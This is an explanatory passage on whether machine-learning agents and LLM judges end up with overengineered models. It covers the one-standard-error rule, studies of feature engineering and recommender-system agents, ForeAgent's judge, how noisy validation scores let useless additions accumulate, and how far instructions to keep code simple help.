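Another approach is to choose the simplest model that performs close to the best. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the one-standard-error rule for doing this. The programmer cross-validates each model by dividing the data into K parts, called folds, and testing the model on each fold after training it on the others. The rule picks the simplest model whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest average. The standard error is the standard deviation of the fold results divided by √K.

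Here is an invented example with five folds, where lower errors are better.

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 0.380 | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.014 |
| One LightGBM model | 0.392 | 0.428 | 0.412 | 0.450 | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.014 |
| Difference | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

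The ensemble has the lowest average error, 0.400, with a standard error of 0.014. The rule therefore accepts any model with an average error up to 0.414 and chooses LightGBM, at 0.410.

In an experiment in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule chose regression models half the size of those with the lowest cross-validation error. The experiment involved no language-model judge, so it is not evidence about a judge's bias.

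The rule can also choose too simple a model, as the last row of the example shows. The ensemble was better on every fold, by a nearly constant amount. Each model's error varied mostly because some folds were harder than others, which affected both models alike. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) found this problem in nuclear physics, where the original rule chose models with far too few resonances (peaks in how strongly a nucleus reacts with neutrons).

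A better version uses the standard error of the difference between the models. *Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) does this and chooses the simpler model only if the difference is within one standard error. In the example, the difference is 0.010 and its standard error is about 0.001, so this version keeps the ensemble.

Someone still has to decide which model is simpler. Both versions also need results from programs that have already run, so they can limit the complexity of the final model but cannot recover a simple program that the judge rejected before it ran.

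## Do agents end up with overengineered models?

Agents sometimes end up with overengineered models, but the clearest cases involve no biased judge. In one experiment, four language models added columns to data tables and kept only those that raised the validation score. Two of them still ended up with lower average test scores than if they had added nothing. A judge that favours complexity could make this problem worse, but no published study appears to have compared the complexity of agents' final models with and without such a judge.

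### What do agents write?

Code tends to grow when a language model revises it repeatedly, as van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues found in *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025). They studied systems in which a model writes an algorithm, the system tests it, and the model tries to improve it. In one of them, LLaMEA, the model revises one program until a version scores better, then revises that version. The number of tokens (words and symbols) in the code rose consistently over the runs, and rose most with GPT-4o.

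More complex programs tended to score better at finding the lowest point of an unknown function and at packing items into bins as they arrive, but simpler programs scored better at finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The first two results are hard to interpret, because programs usually get both longer and better over the course of a run, whether or not the length helps. These programs also contain no trained model, and the language models that wrote them are now old.

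Developers have noticed the tendency too. Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, guidance for Claude Opus 4.5, tells Claude to make only changes that are requested or clearly necessary, and not to add extra features, unrequested tidying or error handling for situations that can't occur. Anthropic probably wrote this because Claude sometimes did these things, but the guidance doesn't show how often. It is also about software in general, and unneeded error handling makes a machine-learning program longer without making its model more complex.

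#### Evidence of the opposite tendency

When language models choose individual features for a table, they can choose too many simple ones. A feature is a column that a machine-learning model learns from, and programmers often compute new ones from the existing columns, such as price divided by floor area. Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, asked four language models to propose 20 features for each of 27 datasets, choosing from a list of 21 operations. They compared these features with those selected by OpenFE, a conventional program that generates every possible feature from the list and keeps the most useful.

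| Method | Most frequent operation | Share of its features | Datasets improved | Average change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFE | rank within a group | 13.4% | 21 of 27 | +0.638% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | average within a group | 19.0% | 16 of 27 | +0.165% |
| Mistral 7B | average within a group | 21.1% | 14 of 27 | +0.164% |
| GPT-4o-mini | multiply | 32.3% | 10 of 27 | −0.507% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | divide | 26.9% | 6 of 27 | −1.161% |

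GPT-4o-mini rarely proposed features such as a rank within a group, for example a house's position by price among the houses in its town. Five operations, four of them basic arithmetic, made up 94% of its features. The larger GPT-4o also preferred simple operations on the four datasets where Küken and colleagues tested it. The preference disappeared when they replaced the operations' names with numbers, so it did not come from the order in which the operations were listed.

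This is consistent with the finding that code grows. Each feature was simple, but adding twenty columns still makes a model more complex.

Agents also use simpler methods than experts for some planning problems. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven recent language models 31 problems from paid consulting projects in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like schedules and deliveries. The table shows how often the agents and the original experts used some of the methods.

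| Method | Agents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose optimization solver | 78.0% | 93.5% |
| Greedy or rule-based construction | 29.6% | 19.4% |
| Listing and checking candidates | 12.3% | 3.2% |
| Splitting the problem into linked parts | 23.2% | 41.9% |

A greedy method builds a plan one choice at a time, without revising earlier choices. Listing candidates is easy to program, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. There were only 31 expert solutions, so 3.2% is one of them.

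The simpler methods may have been good enough. Agents' plans that met all the client's constraints were, on average, 97% to 101% as good as the expert's, depending on the language model. However, 12% to 55% of the plans broke a constraint, and the comparison doesn't show whether the simpler methods were responsible.

#### Many models instead of elaborate ones

The most relevant evidence about current agents comes from Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRSE*. They gave agents 12 hours to improve a strong recommender system on each of six tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Across all the runs, the agents carried out 4,425 experiments, which another language model sorted by type:

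| Type of change | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Combining models in an ensemble | 59.0% |
| Tuning existing settings | 26.2% |
| Changing the training procedure | 6.6% |
| Designing features | 4.2% |
| Changing the model's architecture | 3.1% |
| Changing what the model optimizes | 1.0% |

Agents therefore rarely tried a more sophisticated network and mostly combined networks they already had. In one set-up with Claude Opus 4.8, ensembles accounted for 83.2% of the experiments.

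These shares somewhat exaggerate the role of ensembles, because averaging the predictions of trained models takes little time and an agent can try many combinations in the time it takes to train one new network. Still, the shares suggest that a judge inside such an agent would often have to decide whether an ensemble needs another model, and less often whether a transformer is better than LightGBM. Most tests of judges, including the two detailed cases from Zheng and colleagues, focus on the second kind of choice.

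### How would a biased judge affect the search?

The judge from the previous section is 61.5% accurate, which means that its ratings have a correlation of about 0.35 with quality. Suppose again that the ratings also have a correlation of 0.2 with complexity, and that complexity is unrelated to quality.

When this judge compares two programs, it picks the more complex one with probability

**1/2 + arcsin(0.2)/π = 0.564.**

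The more complex program is better in half of the pairs, so the bias B is small, at about +0.06. DeepSeek's published accuracy would allow a bias as high as +0.385.

Now let the judge choose from ten candidates. The highest of ten draws from a standard bell curve is 1.54 on average, so the judge's favourite is on average

- 0.35 × 1.54 = 0.54 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, and
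- 0.2 × 1.54 = 0.31 standard deviations more complex.

A program 0.31 standard deviations above the average is more complex than about 62% of candidates. The practical effect depends on how much the candidates differ in complexity. If all ten are ensembles of four or five networks, a biased judge can pick a program with at most one extra network. If they range from a linear model to a large ensemble, the extra complexity can be much greater.

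Removing this bias would barely improve the agent's scores. Complexity accounts for 0.2², or 4%, of the variance in the judge's ratings. Removing that part would raise the ratings' correlation with quality from 0.354 to 0.354/√0.96, or 0.361. Pairwise accuracy would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the expected gain from choosing among ten candidates would rise from 0.54 to 0.56 standard deviations. A developer who looked only at accuracy and final scores would probably never notice the bias, even though it makes the chosen programs more complex every time.

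The loss would be larger where complex programs tend to perform worse, which may be the case with a small dataset and no pretrained models. Complex programs also often take longer to run, so the agent has time for fewer experiments.

### What does running the program correct?

If an agent runs the judge's choice and gets a bad score, it can go back to an earlier program. A bad choice therefore usually wastes time but doesn't damage the final model. If the judge always chose badly, the agent wouldn't improve, but it could still return its first working draft.

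But a run measures a program's quality, not its complexity. Suppose the agent runs the favourite from each set of ten and keeps the better-scoring half. In the example, the favourites are on average 0.31 standard deviations more complex than a typical candidate, and the half the agent keeps is still about 0.27 above. The average drops slightly because some programs were rated highly for their complexity and then scored lower than their ratings suggested. Most of the extra complexity remains because, by assumption, it doesn't lower the score.

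The effect of this bias can build up because the agent builds each program on the last one it kept. Suppose each round's candidates revise the current program, and they simplify it as often as they complicate it. If each accepted revision adds 0.27 standard deviations of complexity, ten add 2.7, leaving the program more complex than ten unbiased choices of equal quality would. If the agent's revisions usually add something, as van Stein and colleagues' results suggest, the program would grow even with an unbiased judge.

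### Why do small gains make models grow?

A run's validation score is also an imperfect guide to its test score. Zheng and colleagues found that the two scores agreed on the better solution in 72.2% of pairs. If both scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to a correlation of sin(π × 0.222), or 0.64. The researchers attribute the disagreement to differences between the validation and test data and to overfitting to the validation data.

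Suppose an agent adds something useless to a program, such as a column of random numbers. The validation score will change slightly by chance, and about half the time it will go up. AIDE has no penalty for complexity, so it would treat these chance gains as progress.

The number of useless changes an agent accepts depends on how much each one alters the predictions. If an agent makes 100 small useless changes, each moving the current score up or down at random, about 50 will look like improvements. If it instead rewrites the whole program 100 times without making it better, each version's luck is independent of the others', and it has to beat the luckiest score so far. The second program has a 1/2 chance of being the best yet, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. These chances add up to about four false improvements. Small, separate changes like AIDE's may therefore let more useless parts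 accumulate.

A change with no real effect looks like an improvement about half the time, whether it adds or deletes something, so chance alone does not favour complexity. Programs grow for two other reasons. First, if eight out of ten proposed changes are additions, about eight out of ten false improvements will be additions too. Second, once the agent has kept a useless addition because of a lucky score, deleting it takes the score back down, so the deletion looks like a mistake and the addition stays.

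#### Two examples

The feature experiment by Küken and colleagues shows that this can happen in practice. They added a feature only if it raised LightGBM's average score in ten-fold cross-validation on the training data. The features from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash passed this check but lowered the average score on the test data.

LightGBM with only the original columns is simpler, and it did at least as well as the models with extra features on 17 of the 27 datasets for GPT-4o-mini and on 21 for Gemini. By the definition used here, the models with extra features were overengineered on these datasets, except where no feature passed the check. A few very bad results strongly affected the averages, and all the language models date from 2024. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can end up with an overengineered model by making simple additions and checking each one.

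The recommender experiment gives a weaker example. On a task called IntSR, where one model handles both search and recommendations, five of the seven agent set-ups finished with a lower average test score than the program they started from. Tian and colleagues suggest that this came from overfitting to the validation data and from changes that helped with one job but hurt the other. If the final programs were also more complex than the original, which seems likely after hours of combining models, they were overengineered.

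The agents still beat the starting program in 35 of 42 combinations of task and set-up, with an average gain of 16.1% across all 42. But comparing against the starting program doesn't show whether an ensemble of three models would have done as well as an ensemble of ten. Agents made most of their progress in the first six hours, so the additions from the last six hours would be the best place to look for parts that could be removed.

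### What happened in ForeAgent?

ForeAgent, which Zheng and colleagues built on AIDE, is a direct test of a judge inside a search. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, gives a confidence score when it compares the ten candidates, and a threshold of 0.7 is meant to exclude less confident choices.

They compared it with ordinary AIDE on five scientific tasks, with three 12-hour runs each. The same language model wrote the programs for both agents. The table shows the beat ratio, the share of human competitors whose results the agent beat.

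| Task | AIDE | ForeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how quickly mRNA vaccines break down | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tell icebergs from ships in radar images | 0.475 | 0.531 |
| Predict the air pressure in a ventilator | 0.308 | 0.295 |
| Find cacti in aerial photographs | 0.698 | 0.877 |
| Detect cancer in tissue scans | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Average | 0.695 | 0.739 |

ForeAgent's average was 0.044 higher than AIDE's, a gain of about 6%. The cactus task accounts for roughly four fifths of that gain, and without it the difference would be only about 0.01. AIDE's results on that task varied a lot between runs, while ForeAgent got 0.877 every time. Both agents were at or near the maximum on two of the other tasks, so they had almost no room to differ there.

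The speed results are more impressive. ForeAgent reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time, on average. This speedup is useful, but we can learn little from it about whether the final models were needlessly complex.

#### Did the judge protect the agent from misleading scores?

Zheng and colleagues also looked at each attempt to improve a program, and found that 30.4% of AIDE's changes raised the test score, compared with 53.5% of ForeAgent's. The difference is more than four times its standard error, if we treat the 15 runs of each agent as independent. The judge therefore seems to have filtered out many bad changes.

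They also argue that AIDE's low rate shows how badly noisy validation scores mislead an agent. That doesn't follow, because most of AIDE's changes may simply have been bad. The validation score usually revealed when a change was bad, since it moved in the same direction as the test score in 78.9% of cases, compared with 75.2% for ForeAgent.

The validation and test scores disagreed on 21.1% of AIDE's changes. If half of these were false improvements, where the validation score rose but the test score did not, and half were real improvements that the validation score missed, then about 35% of AIDE's apparent improvements were false. The same rough calculation gives 23% for ForeAgent, which suggests that the judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. If most of the false improvements were additions, the program would have grown without getting better.

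Running more candidates did not help. When ForeAgent ran two from each set of ten, its average beat ratio fell to 0.642, lower than AIDE's, and the validation and test scores agreed in only 64.2% of cases. The paper attributes the drop to the agent seeing more misleading scores when it runs more programs. That is possible, but the results varied so much that the drop could be due to chance, and Foster and colleagues' agent did better when it ran every candidate and kept the one with the best validation score.

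#### How complex were the chosen programs?

Zheng and colleagues did not report the complexity of the programs that ForeAgent chose, rejected or finally returned. They had already used a language model to score complexity in their collection of pairs, and the same method could show whether ForeAgent's choices were more complex than the other nine candidates.

The size of the search trees is weak evidence that the judge did not favour heavy models. In the same 12 hours, AIDE's trees grew to 44 programs on average and ForeAgent's to about 100. If both agents ran every program, AIDE's took an average of about 16 minutes each and ForeAgent's about 7, including the time to write them. Programs that finish sooner are often simpler. But the paper doesn't make clear whether every program ran, and a program can also finish quickly because it is more efficient or because it crashes.

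The confidence gate could also amplify a judge's bias toward complexity. Suppose the evidence gives one program a 65% chance of winning, which is too low to pass the gate. If that program is the more complex one, a biased judge might report 72%, which passes. If it is the simpler one, the same bias might lower the judge's confidence to about 57%, which does not pass. The gate would then let through the complex choice and block a simple one with equally strong evidence.

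Zheng and colleagues found that the judge was more often right when it was more confident. That makes it reasonable to gate on its confidence, but the judge could still be overconfident when it picks complex programs and underconfident when it picks simple ones. Checking this would require comparing its confidence with its accuracy separately for each kind of pick.

### Does it help to tell agents to keep things simple?

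Some developers instruct their agents to prefer simplicity. One example is autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a single agent keeps improving a piece of code along a single path (Fortune, 2026). According to a guide by the software company Verdent, Karpathy instructed the agent that a tiny improvement isn't worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity, but that deleting code without losing performance is always a win.

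The rule addresses both causes of growth. A slightly better score is no longer enough to justify an addition, and the agent has a reason to try deletions. But the agent still decides what counts as "tiny" and "ugly", and an agent that favors elaborate solutions might not apply either word to its own additions.

A numerical threshold would be stricter. Suppose chance differences between two validation scores follow a bell curve, and the agent keeps an addition only if it raises the score by more than a set number of standard deviations of those differences.

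| Smallest gain the agent accepts | Useless additions kept | Additions with a real gain of 1 standard deviation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 50% | 84% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 50% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2% | 16% |

A threshold of one standard deviation would remove about two thirds of the useless additions the agent now keeps. It would also reject half of the additions whose real gain is one standard deviation, and many small gains can together decide a competition. The threshold may therefore suit someone who has to maintain the model better than someone who only wants the highest score.

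Deletions need some tolerance as well. If an agent kept a useless addition because it raised the validation score by luck, deleting it loses that gain, so the agent would never remove it if the score had to stay exactly the same. If the agent accepts a loss of up to one standard deviation, it can delete about 68% of the useless additions it kept for raising the score. This tolerance would also let it delete some useful parts, so it would make sense to check deletions on data that the agent has not used for its other choices.

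#### Rules that depend on the problem

A fixed preference for simplicity, like one for complexity, can be wrong for a particular problem. In van Stein and colleagues' results, simpler code did better on the route problem and worse on the other two. A later system, *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026), selects a measurable feature of the code, such as its total number of tokens, and prompts the language model to increase or decrease it. Machine-learning agents could do something similar with the number of models in an ensemble, if their past runs showed how that number related to the score.

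Instructions can also conflict. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic describes requests that told its coding agent, Claude Code, both to leave suitable documentation and not to add comments. An agent told to get the highest possible score and keep its program simple faces a similar conflict, unless its instructions specify how much score a simpler program is worth.

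#### Has anyone tested these rules?

No published experiment appears to have compared an agent's final models with and without a simplicity rule. The closest evidence is from Anthropic, which removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. For example, it replaced a strict rule about comments with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code. Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after these changes.

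This suggests that newer models need fewer rules in general. It doesn't show that they have stopped overengineering, because the result covers many kinds of instruction at once, and an evaluation that only checks whether code works would not detect unnecessary parts. The change also concerned ordinary programming, where a user can see that a simple request has produced too much code. In machine learning, an extra model in an ensemble may look reasonable and even raise the validation score, so finding out whether it is needed requires removing it and testing the program on new data.
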